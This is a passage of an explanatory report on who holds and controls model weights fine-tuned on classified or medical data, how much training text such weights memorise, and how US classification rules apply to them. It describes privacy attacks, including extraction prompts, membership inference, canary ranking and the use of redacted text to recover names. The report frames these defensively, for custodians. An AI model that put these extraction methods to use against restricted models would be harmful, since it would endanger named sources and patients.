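# Custody and access control for model weights fine-tuned on restricted data

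## Fine-tuned weights, restricted data and the question of custody

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces. They are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model. When an organisation trains a model further on records restricted by law or contract, such as intelligence reports or patients' notes, the file can end up containing some of their content. Someone then has to keep the file, decide who may query the model, and take responsibility for both. Custody means physical and technical control of the file and the machines that run it. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) quotes Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who guesses that one or two hundred people in the US intelligence community care deeply about the problem and that millions of business people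 will face it with lower stakes.

In the main American case, James O'Donnell of MIT Technology Review reported on 17 March 2026, citing a US defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the training would take place in accredited data centres, where a copy of a company's model would be paired with the classified data. The department would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. Trials on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite imagery, would come first.

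Companies' models already worked on classified networks at that point, but they only read classified documents to answer questions and were not trained on them. The Decoder reports that earlier training contracts covered older computer-vision models and commercially available data. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* points out that a model trained on past operations that never became public could give fuller answers about similar situations.

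The department has not announced that such training has begun. Its later public steps mostly concern deployment, which means running models on its networks. In May 2026 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies to deploy their systems on classified networks. The announcement contains nothing about training. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that about 90% of the classified work once done with models from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had moved to other vendors. Vincent also mentions "military-tuned" models, but a vendor can tune a model by retraining it or merely by changing its instructions and filters, and the phrase does not show which was done. A month later, Lawrence (2026) described a different use in *Pentagon launches pilot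 program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, a pilot in which AI helps run the classification process.

Two other pieces of evidence point to training but do not establish it. Contract papers behind The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) allow AI companies to receive military benchmark datasets and refer to future "iterative refinement" of their models. Benchmarks are meant to measure models, but a company could technically train on them. Brandon Stackpole, an Army programme manager, writes in AFCEA's *Building a Specialized GPT* as if fine-tuning on classified libraries were already under way on closed networks. Stackpole names no system, and the piece is an opinion article published by a military communications association.

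Hardware may be one reason for delay. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that a shortage of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips on classified clouds had made it harder for the CIA, the NSA and other agencies to test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT. Fine-tuning a large model generally takes more of this hardware than running it.

### What fine-tuning changes

A language model converts text into numbers and combines them with large tables of weights through a long series of multiplications and additions. The result is a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which is small enough to fit on a portable drive.

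To set the weights, training software runs a passage through the model, compares the model's probabilities with the actual next word, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made that word more likely. Each weight *w* becomes *w* − η · ∂L/∂*w*, where L (the loss) measures how badly the model predicted the text and η is a small step size. A vendor repeats this over trillions of words to produce a base model.

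Fine-tuning continues training from the base model's weights, on a much smaller and more specific set of text. If *W* is one of the base model's tables and Δ*W* is the sum of all the corrections fine-tuning makes to it, the fine-tuned table is *W* + Δ*W*. The restricted data affects only Δ*W*, but ordinary fine-tuning saves only the total. The resulting file is as large as the original, and the influence of each report is spread thinly across billions of numbers. Nobody can remove a paragraph by deleting part of the file, yet whole passages of the training text can survive in recoverable form, an effect researchers call memorisation.

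An adapter stores the correction, Δ*W*, separately from the base weights. In the most common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the base table stays frozen and Δ*W* must be the product of two thin tables, *B* and *A*. A full 4,096 by 4,096 table holds about 16.8 million weights, but if *B* is 4,096 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 4,096, the two together hold only 65,536, or 1/256 as many.

An organisation could keep the vendor's base model and the adapter in different places under different rules, because the restricted data has left a trace only in the adapter. The adapter is small and useless without the matching base model. But engineers often add *BA* back into *W* to make the model run faster, and the merged file then needs the same care as the adapter.

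### Training compared with prompts and retrieval

Restricted text can also reach a model without any training, most simply when a user pastes it into the prompt. The model processes the text without changing its weights, but the service around the model may retain a copy. German warns that a commercial provider might keep an uploaded document in a temporary cache or use it for training later.

Retrieval automates the pasting. In German's example, an analyst who works on Iraq asks how many US warships are in the Persian Gulf. The system searches a closed library of documents, indexed by meaning rather than by keyword, and finds recent classified reports on naval movements. It then sends the relevant passages and the question to a commercial model running on secure servers. The model writes an answer from those passages. Many such systems erase the question and the answer when the session ends.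 Neither the analyst's library nor the model's training data contains classified documents on China, so a question about Chinese weapons would return nothing secret.

Removing a document from a retrieval library prevents the system from drawing on it from the next question onwards, but removing it from a training set after fine-tuning has finished leaves the weights unchanged. A retrieval system can also check each reader's permissions document by document, so retrieval serves as a form of access control.

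Some designs combine fine-tuning with retrieval. Stackpole's article for AFCEA describes a model that trains first on unclassified military text, then on classified libraries inside a network with no internet connection, and then on corrections from cleared analysts. The model must also find and cite documents that support its answer, and may not answer from memory. This rule is a sensible guard against invented facts, but it does much less for secrecy, because the weights still carry the effect of the classified training and someone who took the file could run the model without the rule.

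### Levels, compartments and clouds

The US government classifies information by the harm its release could do to national security: damage for confidential information, serious damage for secret, and exceptionally grave damage for top secret. A clearance makes a person eligible to see material up to a given level, but the need-to-know rule also requires that they need the particular information for official work. Agencies place information on the most sensitive subjects in compartments, which are open only to people they have specifically admitted. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified material that law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect, such as some technical data and personal records.

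The Pentagon applies a separate scale, the Impact Levels, to cloud computing. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* describes Level 5 as the highest authorisation for environments that store and process CUI. GenAI.mil, the department's general chatbot platform, handles data at that level. Level 6 is the standard for classified data, in practice on networks that handle secret material. Level 7 covers top secret and other highly sensitive information, although Breaking Defense (2026) calls the term "semi-official".

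An Impact Level describes the computing environment. Authorisation at Level 6 means that a cloud service may hold secret data, but it does not determine which account holders should see which secrets. The same question arises again when a model has been trained on a large mixed collection.

### Owning, holding and asking

Discussions of military AI often fail to distinguish four roles that different parties can hold. For example, a naval intelligence office might supply ten years of reports on ship movements, and an AI company might supply a copy of its model. A cloud company might then fine-tune the copy on those reports in its accredited data centre and run it there, while analysts at an overseas command send it questions.

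| Position | What it consists of | Holder in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of the data | The right to decide who may use the records, and for what | Naval intelligence office |
| Ownership of the model | Legal rights in the base model, and in the fine-tuned version as far as the contract grants them | AI company |
| Custody | Physical and technical control of the weights file and its machines | Cloud company |
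| Query access | Permission to send questions and receive answers | Analysts |

The naval office can forbid copying but has no means of its own to prevent it, and the cloud company is able to copy the file even though it has no right to. The AI company may own the original model, but none of its employees has clearance to see the fine-tuned version. The analysts never handle the file, but they are the people most likely to read the secrets in it because they receive the model's answers. If the naval office decides to delete the model, it needs the cloud company to delete the file and may also need the AI company's agreement.

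Parts of this arrangement already exist. According to German, Claude first became available on the Pentagon's classified networks through a 2024 deal in which Palantir ran the software platform and Amazon Web Services ran the cloud that hosted it. The vendor and the host were therefore different companies before anyone proposed to train on the data. The terms reported in March 2026 settle only who owns the data, not who would own the fine-tuned weights or who would hold them after training. A department could own every report in the training set and still lack the right to move the resulting model to another host.

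The word "access" obscures the same distinction. "We want access to all the models," said Tim Kosiba, deputy director of the National Security Agency, in August 2026. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) explains that this could mean using a company-controlled service, running a version inside a government environment, or receiving a model for security tests. Only the second would normally put the weights on government-controlled machines. Parts of the agency had already temporarily lost the use of Anthropic's Mythos 5 during an export-control dispute between the company and the administration. They had query access, which depended on decisions made outside the agency.

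Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so any customer can download them, modify them and take custody at once. Most leading models are closed, which limits how far customers can adapt them, as To Vima observed of the Pentagon's agreements. Its deals with Nvidia and the start-up Reflection were partly meant to bring in open models.

### Leaks to the public and leaks between colleagues

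Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, said in MIT Technology Review's report that it is fairly easy to keep a fine-tuned model's classified content off the public internet, but harder to keep it from the wrong people inside the department. According to Engadget, if the whole department shares one model, staff without the right clearance could receive information they should not have.

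The first half of the claim follows from the set-up. Fine-tuning changes a copy of the vendor's model, so the public model is a separate file, unaffected by the classified data. The copy runs on a network with no internet connection, so its contents could reach the public only if someone carried out the file or the answers. Security staff already guard against that, though not always successfully. Stackpole bases the case for trusting such systems on this isolation from outsiders, arguing that the closed network "ensures nothing leaks".

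Isolating a network does not restrict what its users can learn from a model inside it, because they all have legitimate access to the network and query the same weights. Brian Raymond, another former CIA analyst, gave German the example of an Iraq specialist who is not supposed to read reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology. Human colleagues would refuse to hand over those reports, but a model trained on them might reveal the sources' names to anyone who asked in the right way. "Compartmentalization goes out the window," Raymond said. He has a commercial interest in this concern because he runs a company that prepares documents for retrieval systems, but the problem does not depend on that interest. Weights carry no markings to show which parts came from which compartment, so the model file contains nothing to check a user's permissions against.

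The problem grows with the number of users. By May 2026, within five months of its launch, more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil for unclassified work. A classified model with even a small fraction of that audience would serve many people with no need to know most of its training data. The department could train a separate model or adapter for each compartment, but an analyst's question often involves several, and a model confined to one would miss the connections that make training on the whole collection attractive. Harding calls this "kind of a Catch-22" because a model that has taken in enough to be useful "knows too much", while one that has taken in less "can't do its job".

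## How much training data the weights retain

A model trained on a mixed collection of secrets can reveal only what its weights retain. Researchers have measured this since 2018, with results ranging from almost nothing to about half of the records tested. The results depend mostly on how often a record appears in the training data, how many weights the training changes, and how much of the record the tester already has.

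A model that has learned a general pattern, such as how to add two numbers, can give correct answers that never appeared in its training text. A correct answer therefore does not prove that the weights contain a copy of it. A test for memorisation has to rule out answers the model could have worked out or guessed.

### Extraction, membership inference and exposure

Extraction means recovering training text from a model by querying it or examining its weights. In the usual test, a researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens (words or word fragments) of a training passage and has it continue, choosing the most probable token at each step. The passage counts as extractable if the model's next 50 tokens match the original exactly.

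Most chatbots choose at random among the more likely tokens, so the same prompt can give different answers. For this reason, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculated the probability that a model would produce the exact continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Even if each correct token has a 90% chance, the chance of getting 50 in a row is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%, or about one try in a thousand.

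Membership inference is an attempt to tell whether a particular record was in the training set. The attacker must already have the record. In the simplest version, the attacker measures the model's loss on the record and guesses that it was in the training set if the loss is low. In stronger versions, the attacker trains many reference models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles. Researchers often score these attacks by AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random member of the training set above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

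Whether a model trained on a particular document can itself be secret. Suppose a foreign ministry uses its own copy of a diplomatic cable to show that an American intelligence model trained on it. The ministry would learn that someone had intercepted or leaked the cable, even though it already knew the contents.

Canary exposure measures how far a model narrows the search for a secret, even if the secret never appears in an answer. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, planted invented sentences, which they called canaries, in training data. One was "The random number is 281265017". After training, they ranked it against the same sentence with every other nine-digit number, in order of the probability the model gave each. The score is

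exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the true one)

There are a billion possible nine-digit numbers, and log₂ of a billion is about 30. A canary that ranks first has an exposure of 30, one that ranks thousandth has about 20, and one in the middle of the list has 1. Each additional point halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. The maximum depends on the number of candidates, so exposures from canaries of different lengths are not directly comparable.

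The planted number ranked first, but a user who let the model finish the sentence would still have missed it, because the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies the same kind of comparison to fine-tuning and detects slight memorisation that does not show in generated answers. Failure to extract a secret is therefore weak evidence that the weights do not contain it.

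### What the early experiments found

Carlini and colleagues also put one social security number into five megabytes of financial news and trained a network of about 600,000 weights on the resulting text. The network completed the number when given its first two to four digits. It had stored the number even though it was far smaller than its training text and could not have stored all of it.

Stopping training early did not prevent memorisation, because models memorised canaries while they were still improving on unseen text. In one experiment, exposure peaked just when performance on unseen text was best. Depending on the training settings, models of nearly equal accuracy differed widely in how much they memorised.

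Memorisation also depended on the size of the training set. Carlini and colleagues tested Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on billions of word sequences. The model did not measurably memorise a canary that appeared once in a billion sequences, and even 10,000 copies raised the canary's exposure only to 10. A translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs completely memorised a canary that appeared four times.

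Between 2019 and 2023, Carlini and various co-authors established that memorisation grows with the size of the model, the number of times a passage appears in training, and the length of the prompt. Later researchers still rely on these findings. The effect of prompt length shows that a prompt can fail to bring out text that the weights contain.

### How much fits

Random text has no general patterns to learn, so it can be used to measure the most a model can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models from scratch on random sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits of information, so each sequence carries 704 bits. The better a trained model predicts the sequences, the fewer bits are needed to encode them using the model, and the number of bits saved is the amount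 the model has stored.

In models with between 100,000 and 20 million weights, the amount stored rose as the datasets grew, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of each weight raised the figure only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra space went unused.

Other set-ups give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the result with Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight, which was based on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar experiment that used random labels and a different family of models and gave about 0.78 bits.

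These figures allow a rough estimate for an adapter. The rank of a LoRA adapter is the width of its two thin tables, which was 8 in the example of a 4,096 by 4,096 table. A rank-16 adapter on all the main tables of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights has about 42 million weights of its own. At 3.6 bits each, it could hold at most

42,000,000 × 3.6 ≈ 150 million bits ≈ 19 megabytes

At 0.78 bits the limit would be about 4 megabytes. Both figures assume that an adapter stores information as efficiently as the models Morris and colleagues measured, which were whole models trained from scratch. An adapter works on top of a frozen base model and might store information more or less efficiently.

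Even so, 19 megabytes is enough space for ten thousand 500-word reports, which take up about 30 megabytes as plain text but only about 10 after ordinary compression. The base model already predicts common English well, so an adapter could use its space for names, dates and numbers instead. A random nine-digit number takes 30 bits, so 19 megabytes, or about 150 million bits, could hold five million of them. A custodian therefore can't rely much on the capacity limit, because an adapter too small to hold a whole agency's archive could still hold every agent's name.

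The volume of training data protects most of the text in it. Morris and colleagues found that once a dataset exceeds a model's capacity, the model stores less about each passage and relies more on patterns that many passages share. They trained a model of about 1.6 billion weights and tested whether they could tell which passages had been in its training data, where a score of 0.5 means guessing. The score was 0.96 after training on 19 million short passages and 0.55 after training on 171 million. Developers train base models on far more text per weight than that. Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, so their records get less of this protection.

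### Averages and exceptions in base models

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports the most compute-intensive test of membership so far, using more than 4,000 reference models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, trained on ordinary web text. The AUC stayed below 0.7 when a model trained for one epoch (a single pass through its data) on the usual amount of text for its size. For a model with 140 million weights, however, the AUC reached 0.753 after one epoch on a smaller set of about a million examples, and ten epochs on the full set raised it from 0.573 to 0.797.

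Of the 1,000 examples that the attack rated most likely to be members, 713 were. But nobody could have extracted those examples in practice, because even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of success. An attacker may therefore be able to recognise a record as training data without being able to extract it from the weights.

Cooper and colleagues tested how much of 200 individual books 14 open-weight models had memorised, moving a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given only the first few words of the Harry Potter novel, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book. This is probably due in part to famous novels appearing many times on the web, in whole or in part.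 An average over all 200 books would have hidden these exceptions and made the model look fairly safe.

### Fine-tuned models

A fine-tuning set is usually small, specialised and repeated over several epochs, all of which favour memorisation. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, measured how much memorisation depends on the type of text. They fine-tuned models for a single epoch on a million passages from each of six collections, and left out anything that the base model could already reproduce. A model with 1.4 billion weights memorised 0.015% of general web passages and 4.6% of emails from the energy company Enron.

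Much of the difference comes from duplicated and templated text, which is common in email. Military messages and patient notes follow templates too, so the email figure is probably the better guide for them. Memorisation also grew by a factor of 2.5 to 7 for every tenfold increase in the number of weights.

In the same experiments, Borkar and colleagues trained a classifier that a custodian could use before fine-tuning. It predicts, from the base model alone, which passages fine-tuning would make extractable. For web text, the 1% of passages with the highest predicted risk contained over 90% of those that the model went on to memorise. Removing high-risk passages cut memorisation substantially and hardly affected performance. The classifier worked much worse on chatbot conversations, where the top 20% of passages contained only 56% of the memorised ones.

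The most detailed evidence on restricted data comes from medicine. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters on 10,000 real inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System so that the models could suggest diagnoses. The training raised a Llama 3 model's share of correct first diagnoses from 48.6% to 54.8%. The researchers then gave the models the beginnings of records from the training set and checked whether the output contained 30 consecutive tokens that matched the rest of the record.

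With a 50-token prompt, the fine-tuned Llama 3 model reproduced such a run for 2.3% of records, compared with none before fine-tuning. With a 500-token prompt, the figure was 28%, but it was already 7% before fine-tuning, presumably because medical notes contain so much standard wording. Across 10,000 outputs, Li and colleagues found 3,192 pieces of protected health information that matched the patients' notes: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Some of these may have been copied from the prompt or correct by chance, which is easy with ages. Names are harder to get right by chance, although some of them belonged to doctors.

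Removing identifiers before training would have helped only partly. In a manual check of 200 outputs, Li and colleagues found 30 identifiers that their automatic detection tool had missed. They also found 98 other sensitive details, such as histories of drug use and family circumstances, which fall outside the standard definition of protected health information.

The medical models showed the same pattern that Carlini and colleagues had seen in 2018. In one model, memorisation rose sharply by the third or fourth epoch, while performance on unseen records kept improving until the seventh. A hospital that stopped training at the point of best diagnostic accuracy would still have a model that had memorised records. Li and colleagues did not try to simulate a determined attacker, so their counts do not show the worst case.

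Short facts are easier to recover than long passages. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) reports attacks on fine-tuned chatbots that carry out tasks for customers. When the attacker had no context from the original conversations, up to 67% of the values the attack produced, such as phone numbers, were genuine, compared with up to 26% of complete records of what a customer had asked for. When the attacker already had part of a record, these figures rose to as much as 100% for values and just over 70% for complete records.

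Further training does not reliably remove what a model memorised in earlier training. Li and colleagues compared a medical model before and after another round of fine-tuning and found that up to 87% of the memorised passages were common to both versions. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes how fine-tuning can even make a chatbot output text from earlier training that it normally withholds. In a design like Stackpole's, where training on analysts' corrections follows training on classified libraries, the later stage therefore could not be relied on to remove memorised classified text.

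### Adapters compared with full fine-tuning

Adapters change far fewer weights than full fine-tuning, and they memorised less in several experiments. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, fine-tuned GPT-2 models for ten epochs on scientific papers published after GPT-2 was trained. They generated 1,000 samples from each model and checked them with plagiarism-detection software. When the training data held 20 copies of each paper, more than half of the samples from the smallest fully fine-tuned model contained paraphrased training text. With LoRA, an adapter method, the rate stayed close to zero at every model size and level of repetition.

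In *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025) obtained a less reassuring result with larger models. They mixed real medical records into public medical questions and included 30% of the records ten times each. LoRA reduced memorisation by a factor of up to ten compared with full fine-tuning, though the benefit was smaller for Mistral 7B. Bossy and colleagues suggest that Wang and Li saw almost no memorisation because GPT-2 is so small. The attacks also differed, since Wang and Li let their models write freely, whereas Bossy and colleagues prompted theirs with the beginnings of the records.

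The benefit depends heavily on the adapter's rank. Bossy and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights at six different ranks, with these results:

| Adapter rank | Records seen once, recovered exactly | Records seen ten times, recovered exactly | Accuracy on medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03% | 0% | 50.9% |
| 16 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 51.2% |
| 64 | 0.3% | 21% | 51.1% |
| 128 | 0.4% | 37% | 51.0% |
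| 256 | 0.6% | 49% | 54.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.6% | 50% | 53.0% |

Raising the adapter rank from 16 to 64, the rank Li and colleagues used for their hospital models, did not improve accuracy but made repeated records about 70 times easier to recover. An organisation that chooses an adapter for secrecy should therefore start with a low rank and raise it only if the task clearly benefits. Repetition also made records much more likely to be recovered, except at the lowest ranks. At rank 256, a record that appeared ten times was more than 80 times as likely to be recovered as one that appeared once.

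Membership is also detectable in adapters. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.775 for models fine-tuned with LoRA under conservative settings, higher than Hayes and colleagues found for base models after one epoch. The attacks are stronger if the attacker also has the base model, because comparing the two models isolates the effect of fine-tuning. An organisation that builds on an open-weight base model should assume that an attacker has that model.

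### Differential privacy

Low ranks and careful filtering make memorisation less likely without setting a limit on it. Differential privacy does set one. Let *D* and *D*′ be two training sets that differ in a single example, let *M* be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let *S* be any set of possible results. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such *D*, *D*′ and *S*,

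Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

Adding or removing one example can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ, so small values of ε give strong protection. The factor is about 1.6 when ε is 0.5, about 7.4 when ε is 2, and nearly 3,000 when ε is 8.

As *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, no later calculation can weaken the privacy guarantee unless it uses the data again. This is valuable for custody because the same guarantee holds even if someone steals the weights file, merges it with another model or sends the model a million questions.

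The standard method is DP-SGD, a modified form of ordinary training. Each step works as follows:

1. For each example in a small batch, the software calculates a separate gradient *g*, the list of corrections that would help the model predict that example.
2. It clips each gradient to a maximum length *C*. A longer one shrinks to *g* · *C*/‖*g*‖, so no single example can push the weights further than *C* allows.
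3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise from a bell curve whose width is proportional to *C*, divides by the batch size and updates the weights.
4. It adds the privacy cost of the step to a running total. Training has to stop when the total reaches the chosen ε and δ.

The noise is large enough to hide what any one example contributes, but contributions shared by many examples add up and remain visible. Carlini and colleagues found in 2018 that this was the only defence they tried that eliminated memorisation completely, though it reduced performance somewhat.

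The loss is still noticeable. *DP-SelFT* (2026) cites drops of several percentage points on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, for private fine-tuning with LoRA. Private fine-tuning of the whole model does worse because the noise disturbs many more weights. *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential* (2026) notes that large models tolerate the noise surprisingly well in ordinary fine-tuning, but predicts more trouble for training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, because the useful signal is a small difference that noise can easily obscure. Corrections from analysts would often take the form of such pairs.

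Google's VaultGemma team trained a model with 1 billion weights under differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that private models still perform worse than ordinary ones. The team also warns that private fine-tuning alone can give "a false sense of security", because it does not protect the data used to train the base model. This matters less in the defence case, where the secrets enter only during fine-tuning.

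Choosing ε is difficult because tests give little guidance. *LLM-CEG* (2026) reports that the success of membership attacks barely changed between ε values of 0.5, 2 and 8, although the privacy guarantee is far weaker at 8 than at 0.5. An organisation that picks 8 because known attacks fail and the model works better is assuming that nobody will invent a stronger attack.

The guarantee also covers only one example at a time, usually one document or passage, which is a particular problem for intelligence. If a secret appears in *k* examples, the bound on its total effect weakens from e^ε to e^(*k*ε). With ε = 2, the bound for an agent's name that appears in ten reports is e²⁰, or about 485 million, which is no protection in practice.

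One remedy is to treat all the reports about one agent as a single example and clip them together, but this requires someone to find them all, including those that use a code name or only describe the person. Bossy and colleagues cite earlier doubts about whether ordinary language can be divided this way, and a study that extracted personal details from models trained with differential privacy.

Differential privacy protects individual records but deliberately preserves patterns that many records share, since a model is supposed to learn those. This is fine for a hospital, because a link between a drug and a side effect is medical knowledge, but a navy may need to keep the pattern itself secret. If hundreds of reports show that the navy's submarines avoid a certain strait in winter, a differentially private model can learn that and reveal it to anyone who queries it.

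### The average record and the worst one

One argument for training on restricted data is that most training text never comes back out. Borkar and colleagues could extract only 150 web passages in a million. In tests by Bossy and colleagues, fewer than 1% of the medical records that appeared once were recoverable at any rank. The highest rates also come from tests where the tester already had the beginning of the record, and a spy with that kind of access might do better to steal the documents themselves.

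This argument is good when the harm from a leak is roughly proportional to the number of records leaked, but much weaker when a single record can get someone killed. A custodian of intelligence reports has to plan for a leak of the most damaging record, such as one that names an agent. Such a name is easier to recover than an average passage because it is short and unusual and may appear in dozens of reports. The standard extraction test, which requires 50 matching tokens, would not detect a leak of the name alone.

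People inside an agency are also more likely than outsiders to hold part of a document, because staff often receive redacted versions of reports they are not allowed to read in full. The text just before a blacked-out name is the kind of prompt that brings out memorised text.

An attacker cannot easily tell real names from invented ones, because a model will usually produce a plausible name whether or not it has memorised the right one. This makes the model a poor source for anyone who needs certainty, but a hostile intelligence service does not, because it can investigate everyone on a short list. If two names in three were genuine, as with the phone numbers from the task bots, the list would be very valuable, and it would also endanger the people wrongly named.

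Before anyone gets query access, a custodian could test the few hundred names whose disclosure would be most dangerous. The custodian would put each name and thousands of invented names into the same sentence, then rank them by the probability they receive in the fine-tuned model and in the base model. If a name rises to the top after fine-tuning, the weights almost certainly contain it. If it does not, a different sentence might still cause the model to produce it, so replacing such names before training is safer.

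## Which secrecy, privacy and export rules attach to the weights

Most secrecy and privacy rules protect information in any form, so they can apply to a weights file. But they were written for documents and databases, and rarely specify how much protected content a file must retain before it counts as protected. European data protection regulators have published a test for this. Courts in Munich and London have reached opposite conclusions in copyright cases, and the office that oversees US classification has not addressed the question in its published notices.

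### The US notice on AI

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, sets the US government's standards for marking and protecting classified information. On 30 March 2026, thirteen days after the first report of the Pentagon's training plans, it reminded agencies in Notice 2026-01 that existing orders and regulations on classified information and controlled unclassified information (CUI) apply in full to AI systems (ISOO, 2026).

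The notice's only prohibition is that agency staff may not enter classified information or CUI into an AI system connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to any other environment that lacks the necessary accreditation. Copying reports into a training set presumably counts as entering them, although the notice doesn't mention fine-tuning.

The phrase about outside infrastructure is harder to apply. A cloud company owns and runs its accredited data centre, so a literal reading might forbid the arrangement the Pentagon was discussing. ISOO probably meant outside infrastructure without accreditation, since companies had already been running classified clouds for years. An agency that plans to train in a classified cloud should still get written confirmation of that reading.

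ISOO also defines an AI system as "open" if it takes in new information as it runs and may change its outputs or internal parameters in response, and "closed" if it stays the same until developers or administrators change it. An "asymmetric" system takes in outside information but does not pass on what its users type. These terms do not depend on whether the vendor publishes the weights, so a published model such as Llama is a closed system when run without updates.

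A model that an agency has fine-tuned on secret reports and then frozen is a closed system under the definitions from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), even if its weights contain secrets. The definitions help an agency judge whether one user's question could affect the answer another user gets later, but they do not cover what a model learned before deployment. They also fit chatbots poorly, because ISOO describes closed systems as giving the same output for the same input, while most chatbots' answers vary. The prohibition does not depend on these categories, so it applies to closed systems too.

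Responsibility stays with each agency. ISOO advises agencies to update their policies and to involve their chief information officer, chief information security officer, CUI programme manager, classification staff and IT staff. ISOO does not make any of them responsible for deciding how to classify a trained model. By early December 2026, it had listed nine later notices, on subjects such as declassification and locks, but none on AI.

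### A model with one Secret and one Top Secret source

Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, governs most US classified information. Suppose an agency fine-tunes a model on a Secret report about a foreign port, due for declassification in 2035, and a Top Secret report about submarines, due for declassification in 2045.

Anyone who puts classified information into a new document must carry over its classification. ISOO's *Marking Classified National Security Information* (2010) calls this derivative classification and defines it as "incorporating, paraphrasing, restating, or generating in new form" information that is already classified. The executive order covers information regardless of its physical form, so it can apply to a file of model weights. If the model can reproduce or paraphrase a secret passage from the submarine report, the file contains classified information.

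The order does not settle whether weights are classified if tests recover no secrets from them. On a broad reading, training always generates the source information "in new form", so any weights trained on a secret report are classified. On a narrow reading, the order protects only knowledge that someone can communicate, so weights are not classified if nobody can recover a secret from them. Under the order, officials also must not classify information when there is significant doubt about the need to classify it.

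The broad reading is the safer working rule. The instruction about doubt concerns whether information needs to be secret, and officials have already decided that both reports do. It is still unclear whether the weights contain the reports, and failure to extract them is weak evidence that they are absent, as tests with planted canaries showed in 2018.

Once the agency treats the file as classified, the regulations in the eCFR's *Classified National Security Information* (2010) settle much of the labelling:

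| Item | Rule | Result for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Level | The highest level of any part | Top Secret |
| Duration | The longest duration of any source | Classified until 2045 |
| Sources | A list on or attached to the document | A list of both reports, kept with the weights |
| Storage media | The highest level of the contents | A drive marked Top Secret |
| Drafts | The highest level of the contents, with full document controls after 180 days or on release outside the originating office | Top Secret markings on copies saved during training |

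The duration rule has a much larger effect on a big training set. Information that would reveal a human intelligence source can stay classified for up to 75 years, under a marking with no fixed date. One such report among a million would give the whole model that marking, and declassifying all the others would not remove it.

Other rules were written for documents that people can read. Each paragraph normally needs its own marking so that readers can tell which parts are secret, but weights have no paragraphs. Where material cannot carry markings, the originator must give its holders written instructions for protecting it. An agency can therefore label the whole file, but it cannot separate the port report from the submarine report.

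The derivative classifier must also be a named person, not an office or team. That person could be the engineer who started the training or the official who approved the data. The official is the better choice, because approving a training set includes checking the classification of each source.

An adapter may be easier to classify if it is stored separately from the base model. Under the regulations, a cover letter with a secret attachment can carry a note that the letter is unclassified without the attachment. By analogy, a vendor's unclassified base model would remain unclassified without the adapter. The analogy no longer holds after an engineer merges the two, because the adapter is no longer a separate part that can be removed.

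The closest rule for a model's answers covers pages that a database generates in response to a query. If the system can determine the classification of the information on the page, the page carries that marking. Otherwise, it carries the highest classification in the database and a warning not to use it as a source for classifying other documents. Because weights hold no markings, a model trained on data that includes Top Secret material would produce Top Secret answers under this rule, even about a port's opening hours. An analyst would need to find the original report before reusing an answer in a classified document.

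### Unclassified sources that reveal a secret together

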